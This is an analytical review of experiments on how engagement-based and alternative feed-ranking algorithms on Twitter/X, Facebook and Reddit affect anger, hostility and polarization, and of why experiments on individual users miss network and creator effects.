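In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked timeline while an overlay kept them from reading the tweets early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. For each tweet in both sets, participants then judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to a political side and how the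 tweet left them feeling about each side.

The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in SD. Every difference is statistically significant.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
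| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The team had predicted that ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their ranking for whether it brings people back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about. The last two rows show that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement was a tolerable guide to their tastes in general. For political tweets, though, ranking by engagement served them worse than a plain list of new tweets.

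Milli and colleagues then worked out what a timeline based on stated preference would have looked like. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness.

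Hostility fell mostly because the stated-preference timeline contained fewer tweets from the other side, rather than because readers preferred civility. Readers therefore saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. For example, a Democrat would see fewer Republican attacks on Democrats, but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans. Readers' opinions of their opponents did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

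Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference would have shown people slightly fewer posts from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice, in which case asking people to stop and think will not remove it.

A small change to how the rule breaks ties gave better results. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible answers. Suppose a user wants six of the twenty tweets, is indifferent to nine and rejects five. The tie-breaking rule then decides which of the nine fill the remaining four places. When the researchers gave those places to the less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the user's own side did not increase. The selected tweets score just as well on the user's own ratings, but someone other than the user has chosen the tie-breaking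 criterion.

The stated-preference timeline is only a simulation, which the team had not preregistered, and nobody spent any time using it. It used each person's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to rely on rough predictions of them. It also kept ten tweets out of twenty, while a real feed might keep ten out of a thousand. Even people who blame optimization itself would expect little damage from such weak optimization, so the simulation is better evidence about the choice of metric than about what happens when a platform optimizes hard for the better metric.

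### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's real feeds on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They first described the experiment in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

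The idea for the goal came from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023), which turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a score for ranking posts. In the X experiment, a language model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to cooperation between the parties and a biased reading of politicized facts. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a third of the political posts participants saw were hostile by this standard, and these made up 10.6% of their whole feed.

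The participants were American Democrats and Republicans who agreed to use X on a computer. The team admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. In all, 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days with the normal feed, participants in the treatment groups had seven days with a changed one:

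- In the first experiment (727 people), a browser extension moved hostile posts so far down that participants reached them only if they kept scrolling. They saw 91% fewer of them than the control group.
- In the second (529 people), the extension inserted a hostile post about once every 30 posts. It took these from other participants' feeds and matched them to the reader's politics. Exposure rose by 23%.

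| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed (0–100) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

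The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Both day-after intervals almost touch zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more persuasive, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. Nobody measured how long the change in warmth lasted.

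The two effects are about the same size, although one followed a 91% fall in exposure to hostile posts and the other a rise of only 23%. If feelings changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the rise should have had about a quarter of the effect of the fall, or roughly half a degree. The inserted posts may have had a stronger effect because they came from outside the participant's usual feed. But half a degree is also within the confidence interval, so the similarity may be due to chance.

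Participants were very unlikely to have been trying to please the researchers, since 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X. Jia, a co-author, stressed to Northeastern University that the team had not removed any posts, because of concerns about censorship. The distinction between reranking and removing posts matters less than it sounds when people see 90% fewer of the posts in question.

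Piccardi and colleagues also tested whether the change would hurt a platform's engagement. They found no significant difference in sessions, time spent, likes or reshares, although likes and reshares fell slightly with fewer hostile posts and rose slightly with more. With 1,256 participants, the study could have missed a modest loss of engagement.

In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This weakens the case for blaming the engagement metric, because it suggests that ranking by engagement would fill a feed with politics, some of it hostile, without favouring hostile political posts over moderate ones. The result is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 SD of extra anger that Milli and colleagues found in ranked political tweets, but the two studies measured different things, and X had changed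 its ranking between them.

### Bridging posts on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was bigger and longer. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new ranking systems, had a panel of judges assess the entries, and chose three. They added two of their own and tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension intercepted each batch of posts from the platform, sent it to the team's server, and displayed the posts the server returned.

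Several of the five use *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that appeal across a political divide. A simple version scores a post by the approval of whichever side likes it less. Suppose Republicans rate one post 5 out of 5 and Democrats rate it 2, while both sides rate another post 3. An ordinary system that adds up approval would rank the first post higher, because its average is 3.5 against 3. This version of bridging would rank the second post higher, because its lower score is 3 against 2. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts, relies on the same basic idea, and Meta has used bridging as a signal for ranking comments.

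The five rankers worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** sorted posts and comments by six qualities that software had detected in the text: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, scoring at least 3 out of 5 with each.
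- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts, mainly with ones that broke political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative's praise for a Democrat.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two rankers also show how easily a well-meant metric can go wrong. The team originally planned to have them reward nuance but dropped that quality after discovering that the software was mostly detecting long comments, so the rankers would have promoted length instead.

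The team screened more than 250,000 people to find participants. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, which included keeping it for at least a week. About 53% of those 9,386 answered at least one of the two later surveys. The project ran for six months, but participants had used their new feeds for about three to four months by the last survey in January, because the rankers started in September or October.

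The table gives polarization and user experience in standard deviations (SD) and time in minutes per day on a computer. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
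| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

**Polarization** fell slightly with every ranker, though only two of the five decreases were individually significant. The differences between rankers are mostly too small to interpret. For example, penalizing toxic posts seems to have helped, but the two versions of Uprank Bridging did not differ significantly.

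The combined result of −0.027 SD is marked as statistically significant, but it is also less secure than that implies. Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it likelier that one will look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p value below 0.005, and the published figures imply about 0.02 for polarization. On the feeling thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from a narrowing of about 3 points to a very slight widening.

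Stray and colleagues compare that narrowing with the result of Piccardi and colleagues' X experiment, which measured something slightly different, warmth towards the other party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants became a little warmer towards the other party and about equally cooler towards their own, and neither change was significant by itself. Liking one's own party less reduces affective polarization as researchers define it, but few people would call it a gain in mutual understanding.

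**Time spent** fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The changes in minutes are small because desktop use was low to begin with, at about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not necessarily the best available even for holding people's attention, so a healthier feed might not reduce use.

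The published increase of 0.32 minutes on X may describe only the two Uprank Bridging rankers, not all five, because the combined results for time match the separate results for those two to within 0.001 of a minute on every platform. Averaging the five rankers' separate results for X, weighted by their numbers of participants, gives an increase of 0.13 minutes. The combined estimate need not equal this average, partly because the two bridging rankers started a month earlier. The results for individual rankers still support the weaker claim that some changes of goal increased time on X and one, Diverse Approval, clearly reduced it.

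**User experience** got worse. The survey asked whether, on each platform, people had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. The combined effect of −0.038 SD is small, but unlike the polarization result, it would remain significant under the strict correction. It came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed other posts to make room. News can also be depressing, and posts that contradict one's assumptions can be unpleasant to read.

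The researchers found no overall effect on well-being, support for political violence, empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news. Add News was meant to inform people but did not measurably increase what they knew. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### Counting likes more, and counting only one's own side

The rankers in these field experiments scored posts by their text. On real platforms, posts also rise in the ranking when earlier users engage with them. D'Ignazi and colleagues reproduced this feedback loop with lists of ten news items and varied two features of the ranking.

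Each click added one point to an item's popularity. If the person also said they would like or share the item, it gained a further η points, with η set to either 0 or 100 in the experiment. The parameter λ set how far the ranking was personalized. A click counted in full in the ranking shown to people with the same politics, and 1 − λ times as much in the rankings shown to the other political groups. Everyone saw the same list when λ was 0, while left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had separate lists when λ was 1.

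Suppose one story gets 10 clicks and 3 people say they would like or share it, while another gets 8 clicks and 4 people say so. With η = 0, only clicks count, and the first story leads by 10 points to 8. With η = 100, each person who would like or share a story adds 100 points, and the second leads by 408 to 310. The higher weight favours people with extreme views, who like and share more. Raising λ to 1 also stops one side's clicks from offsetting the other's.

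Human participants had either both features or neither. The team tested all four combinations only in simulations, with artificial readers that behaved like 432 people the team had studied earlier.

Together, the features moved far-right and far-left stories up the lists for readers on the same side. With both off, centrist stories had an average position of 2.4 out of 10 and far-right stories 7.7. With both on, far-right stories averaged 3.2 in the list for right-wing readers, and centrist stories fell to 5.5. Far-left stories rose from 6.0 to 4.1 in the left-wing list. Moving up one place made an item only about 9% more likely to get a click, but each extra click helped keep the item there for the next reader. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly.

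The two simulated features correspond roughly to the two sides of the dispute about causes. Rewarding likes and shares is mostly a change of metric. Separate lists keep the same metric but fit the ranking more closely to each group's behaviour, which is a form of stronger optimization. Both features made reading more extreme and more polarized, so the simulations partly support each side. They do not show that stronger optimization of a better metric would have the same effect, because every version ranked by some kind of engagement.

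The reliability of that division depends on how well artificial readers stand in for people. The team tested two of the combinations with both artificial and human readers, and the results agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88 across topics. The results for the other two combinations are still predictions. The team paid 1,534 participants £1.50 each, so checking those predictions in a second experiment of the same size would cost about £2,300 in participant payments.

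### New goal, old pool of posts

The field experiments appear to support the view that the metric matters, because one kind of harm fell slightly when feeds were still ranked but for a different goal. However, any re-ranker disturbs the order that the platform had optimized for engagement, so people may have benefited because engagement had less influence, regardless of what replaced it. Neither field experiment included a group whose posts the researchers shuffled at random, which would have tested this directly.

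Piccardi and colleagues' second experiment gives a partial answer. Inserting hostile posts also disrupted the platform's order, but it made people feel colder towards the other party. Disrupting the order can't by itself explain effects in both directions, so the kind of post the feed favours must matter. Stray and colleagues' results are harder to interpret this way, because three of their five rankers added or replaced posts. Add News, which had the largest effect on polarization, kept the platform's posts in their original order and inserted others between them. Only one ranker that did nothing but reorder posts had a significant effect.

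The platform's own choice of posts also limits what a re-ranker can do. Suppose a platform picks 50 posts from 1,000 candidates, and 6 of the 50 are hostile because hostile posts draw engagement. A re-ranker can move those 6 to the bottom. Someone who stops after 20 posts will then miss them, but someone who reads all 50 will see the same posts as before. The re-ranker also can't add friendly posts from the 950 that the platform passed over. The stated-preference timeline had the same limitation, since engagement ranking had selected about half of its candidates. Milli and colleagues note that people might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them. These studies therefore tested a new goal applied after engagement ranking, and a platform that used the new goal from the start might get larger or different effects.

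The treatment also affected only a small part of what participants saw. The extensions worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day per participant on the three platforms. Just over half of the participants had reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For them, the new rankers probably affected less than a tenth of that time.

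Ranking for different goals had side effects, which could support the view that optimization does harm whatever the metric. Ranking by stated preference reduced hostility but also narrowed the range of political voices. Add News was among the best rankers for reducing polarization and the worst for user experience. In a subgroup analysis, participants who were not Democrats scored 0.15 SD lower on questions about recent news when they had any of the new rankers, though this was one of many subgroup comparisons and may be chance. These side effects look like the pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where whatever the goal leaves out gets worse. But the ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization about as much as Add News without a significant loss of user experience. In the simulated timeline, a tie-breaking rule was enough to prevent the narrowing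 of political voices.

Neither field experiment had a group with a chronological feed, so the results do not show that changing the goal works better than switching ranking off. Comparing them with the 2020 Facebook experiment does not help much, because the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's effect of 0.027 SD is smaller than the 0.032 SD that Guess and colleagues could reliably detect. A chronological feed could have reduced polarization by just as much in 2020 without the experiment reliably detecting it.

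## What experiments on individual users cannot detect

The field trials that measured attitudes all changed the feeds of a small share of a platform's users. Everyone else, including participants' friends and the people whose posts they read, kept the usual feed. Anyone deciding whether a platform should change its ranking needs to know something else:

total effect = average outcome if everyone has the new feed − average outcome if everyone has the old feed

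An ordinary experiment compares treated and untreated people while almost everyone around them has the old feed. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which describes Facebook's testing methods, explains that the result matches the total effect only if one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. Statisticians call such effects on other people *interference*.

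### Splitting the total effect

Ranking can affect a reader in three ways:

- The **direct effect** comes from the posts that ranking selects for her own feed.
- The **effect through other users** comes from what her friends see, which influences what they like, comment on and reshare.
- The **effect through posting** comes from people who learn what ranks well and write more of it.

A small experiment barely changes ranking's influence on what people post, because people who post respond to their whole audience. Suppose a civil post and a divisive post would each get 1,000 views without ranking, and ranking raises only the divisive post's views, to 1,500, an advantage of 50%. If the platform switches ranking off for a random 1% of the audience, the divisive post gets 0.99 × 1,500 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,495 views. Its advantage is still 49.5%, so politicians and publishers have no reason to write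 differently. Twitter's unranked group and Kalra's treatment group in India were both about this size.

A second invented example shows how much an experiment could miss. The accounts a reader follows supply 100 posts, 20 of them divisive, and ranking again gives each divisive post 50% more views. Of those 20 posts, friends reshared three after seeing them in their own ranked feeds, and writers produced another five only because divisive posts rank well. If any divisive posts disappear, civil posts replace them.

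| Who loses ranking | Divisive posts among the 100 | Divisive share of what the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 27% |
| Only the reader | 20 | 20% |
| The reader and her friends | 17 | 17% |
| Everyone, for long enough that writers adapt | 12 | 12% |

The total effect is 15 percentage points, but an experiment on individual readers would measure only 7. Such an experiment can also overstate the effect. A chronological feed rewards frequent posting, so writers of divisive posts might respond by posting more. If 25 of the 100 posts became divisive, the total effect would be only about 2 points, less than the 7 measured in the experiment.

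### What other users add

The effect through other users can be larger than the direct effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Facebook showed Americans a message that let them announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their Facebook friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes.

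Strangers influence each other too. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a Facebook field experiment that reached about a million users. Showing earlier users' comments under a post raised later engagement with it by 13%. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) made small random changes to the ratings of Reddit posts. A positive change raised a post's final rating by 11% on average, and a negative one lowered it by 5%. Some of that influence probably came through ranking, since Reddit shows highly rated posts to more people.

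None of these experiments changed a ranking formula, so they do not show how much ranking adds to users' influence on one another. The Indian experiment comes closer to showing this. Without personalization, the heaviest viewers of toxic posts shared fewer of them, so other people may have seen fewer too. But Kalra could not tell whether these users shared fewer because of what the feed showed them or because they were losing interest in the platform.

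### How likes teach people to express outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied how feedback affects what people post. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and trained software to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish someone. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers adjusted for how much each user tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets.

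At that rate, a 50% advantage in likes would be associated with 1% to 2% more outrage the next day. Such small changes could add up over months, but the association was weaker for people who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers reward. If so, an experiment on established users would miss most of that learning.

These data can't establish cause, so the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network, looked at 12 of its tweets, and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Their goal was to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes. Among people who had seen only neutral tweets, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. Among people who had seen mostly outraged tweets, the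 odds rose by only about 4%, but most of them had chosen outrage from the start.

In the other experiment, people in the neutral network earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those. People therefore seem to learn to post whatever earns likes, whether or not it expresses outrage. The experiments are strong evidence that such learning is possible, but weaker evidence that it matters on real platforms, because participants were trying to collect likes and chose from tweets that other people had written. The experiments also didn't involve ranking, which would strengthen the learning of outrage only if it brought outraged posts a larger audience, as Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter suggests it did.

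### What extra reach does to posting

To test how people who post respond to a larger audience, Facebook randomly chose 2% of content producers and showed their posts to more of their followers (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*). Compared with another random 2%, these producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but they posted only 0.19% more. When Facebook split the producers by a trait that predicted their response well, posting rose by 1.5% in one group and by 0.11% in the other.

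An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), Eckles and his co-authors found in 2016 that encouragement from peers raised posting on Facebook by about 0.7%.

These small numbers describe how much people posted, not what they posted. Facebook also gave the chosen producers more reach for everything they wrote, so they had no reason to replace a civil post with a divisive one. To test the incentive in the invented example, Facebook would have had to give some producers extra reach for their civil posts only.

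Evidence about what kind of posts people write is mostly observational. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. Politicians may have more to gain from hostility than other posters. Rathje and colleagues found that mentioning the other side predicted shares much more strongly for members of Congress than for news outlets. European parties also told Facebook that its 2018 formula rewarded hostile posts.

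In *Spiral of Silence* (2025), a theoretical model of why people post, toxic content increases if toxic users enjoy negative reactions instead of being put off by them. Platforms can also influence posting without changing the ranking. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), an experiment on an independent social media platform, treatments that encouraged curiosity made people's posts slightly less toxic, though toxicity was low to begin with.

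### Giving whole groups the same feed

Randomizing groups of connected people can capture more of the total effect. Facebook uses software to divide users into clusters that often interact, then assigns each cluster to one version of the product. Karrer and colleagues describe a test of Facebook Stories that used this method.

The test replaced a row of emojis under each story with a single button that opened them. Viewers with the new design sent 24% fewer emoji replies, 11% more text replies, and fewer replies overall. When Facebook randomized individual viewers, it detected no effect on the people who created stories, because each creator received replies from viewers with both designs. When it randomized clusters, the number of people creating stories each day fell by 0.25%. This figure probably understates the total effect, since only about 40% of interactions took place within clusters.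 Creators in clusters with the new design received only 6% fewer emoji replies, compared with the 24% drop in emoji replies sent by viewers with that design.

The main drawback of randomizing clusters is lower precision. People in a cluster tend to resemble each other, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 strangers. If each cluster has 100 people and the attitudes of any two members have a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs about six times as many people for the same precision, by the standard formula 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would widen from about ±0.03 SD to about ±0.07 SD. Facebook can make up for this by counting clicks from millions of users, but attitude surveys rarely reach that many people.

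LinkedIn has used a related method, EgoCluster, since 2019. It builds each cluster around one creator and the people who see that creator's posts. According to *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023), the company had a practical reason for using it, since low-quality viral posts can increase individual users' engagement while doing harm overall. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that the creators EgoCluster selects tend to be unrepresentative and that some interference between clusters remains.

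Randomizing whole regions keeps more friends and local publishers in the same experimental group, but leaves few regions to compare. The Facebook experiment on comments had only 18 clusters of ZIP codes. Regional experiments also do little to change the incentives of national figures. If ranking gave a senator's divisive posts a 50% advantage, switching it off in a region with 5% of her audience would reduce that advantage only to 47.5%. For a local newspaper with the same initial advantage and 80% of its readers in the region, the advantage would fall to 10%.

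Outside researchers can rarely use these designs. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to experiments with browser extensions, acknowledges that the method cannot change the feeds of entire groups together. Researchers can sometimes recruit existing communities instead, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment that used Reddit's division into separate forums. They also point out that platforms have long used cluster designs to test their own products, while the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 randomized individuals.

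### Randomizing creators, and holding users back for years

Randomizing creators, as Facebook did when it gave 2% of them more reach, measures their response directly. But creators compete for space in the same feeds, so if half of them get more reach, the other half get less and may post less. The comparison then exaggerates the effect of changing everyone's reach, though this bias is small when only 2% get a boost. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a test that assigned users and creators together, because comparing two groups of users who share the same creators cannot detect an effect on those creators. Such a test requires control of both sides of the platform, and a small group of creators may not supply enough posts to fill a feed.

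A long-term holdout keeps a random group of users on an old version for months or years. Twitter's unranked group and Facebook's two-year test without quality ratings were holdouts. The company has to maintain outdated software, and the people in the holdout miss later improvements. A holdout can detect slow changes in its own members, but one with only 1% of the audience gives nobody a reason to write differently, however long it lasts.

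### Whether six months is long enough

Stray and colleagues argue that their six-month trial "likely captured equilibrium effects", meaning that users had finished adjusting to the new feeds. They cite industry experience that this adjustment takes about three months. The attitude results barely meet that standard, because the last survey came only three to four months into the treatment.

Other industry evidence suggests that some effects take longer. In an experiment by the music service Pandora, described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. When YouTube made its home-page recommendations more varied, the effect on daily viewing was still growing in a test that ran for over four months. But some effects fade quickly. In a test of a Microsoft application, reported in *Novelty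 and Primacy* (2021), a large first-week drop in page views was no longer significant by the end of the third week.

Recommenders also take time to adapt to changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports on a campaign that changed at most one in 400 recommendations on a video platform. Usage rose by about 2% during the week of the campaign, and some of the effect lasted for several more weeks, apparently because the recommender had adapted to the campaign. In trials with browser extensions, the platform also keeps learning from what participants click.

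Three months is therefore a reasonable guess for how long people take to change how they use an app, but these tests give little indication of how long attitudes take to change. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare experiments that remove a feature to asking experienced Duolingo users to stop using the language app for a week, which would reveal little about how much it had taught them.

Even if every participant had gotten used to the new feed, the people writing the posts had not begun to adapt to it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only the direct effect. They expect the indirect effects to reduce polarization further, because less polarized users share less polarizing content and creators would have a reason to be more constructive.

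### How the missing effects bear on each view

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments on individuals to understate effects on society in most cases, but they also give an example where experiments overstate them. Trials found that the corrections in X's Community Notes work, but a model based on data from the 2020 US election predicted that they would hardly reduce people's exposure to false claims. Many posts spread widely before a note appears, and later observational studies confirmed that the notes were too slow. Since the error can go in either direction, we can't assume that the effects these experiments miss would support any one of the three views.

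People who blame the engagement metric can argue that Facebook's formula led politicians and publishers to start attacking their opponents long before 2020. Participants whose feeds were no longer ranked that autumn still read those attacks, so the lack of change in their attitudes would understate the harm. This argument depends on evidence that the formula changed what people wrote, and most of that evidence comes from the parties' own accounts and before-and-after comparisons.

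For people who blame optimization itself, the effects that these experiments miss are a reason to distrust good results from new metrics. People wrote the posts in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge for the platforms' existing formulas, and nobody had yet tried to game the new rankers. In *CHASE*, a simulation in which language models repeatedly rewrote documents for a fixed ranker, the features that ranked well became less closely tied to independently judged quality over 20 rounds. If posters learned to imitate compassion or reasoning in the same way, a platform-wide launch might achieve less than the trial did. But the simulation used search documents, and its results varied widely between topics.

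Those who think users matter more than ranking can point out that followers also give likes in a chronological feed. If followers reward outrage, switching ranking off for everyone would leave much of the incentive to post it. The small response to extra reach on Facebook also fits their view, but that experiment would not have detected producers who posted as often as before but more angrily.
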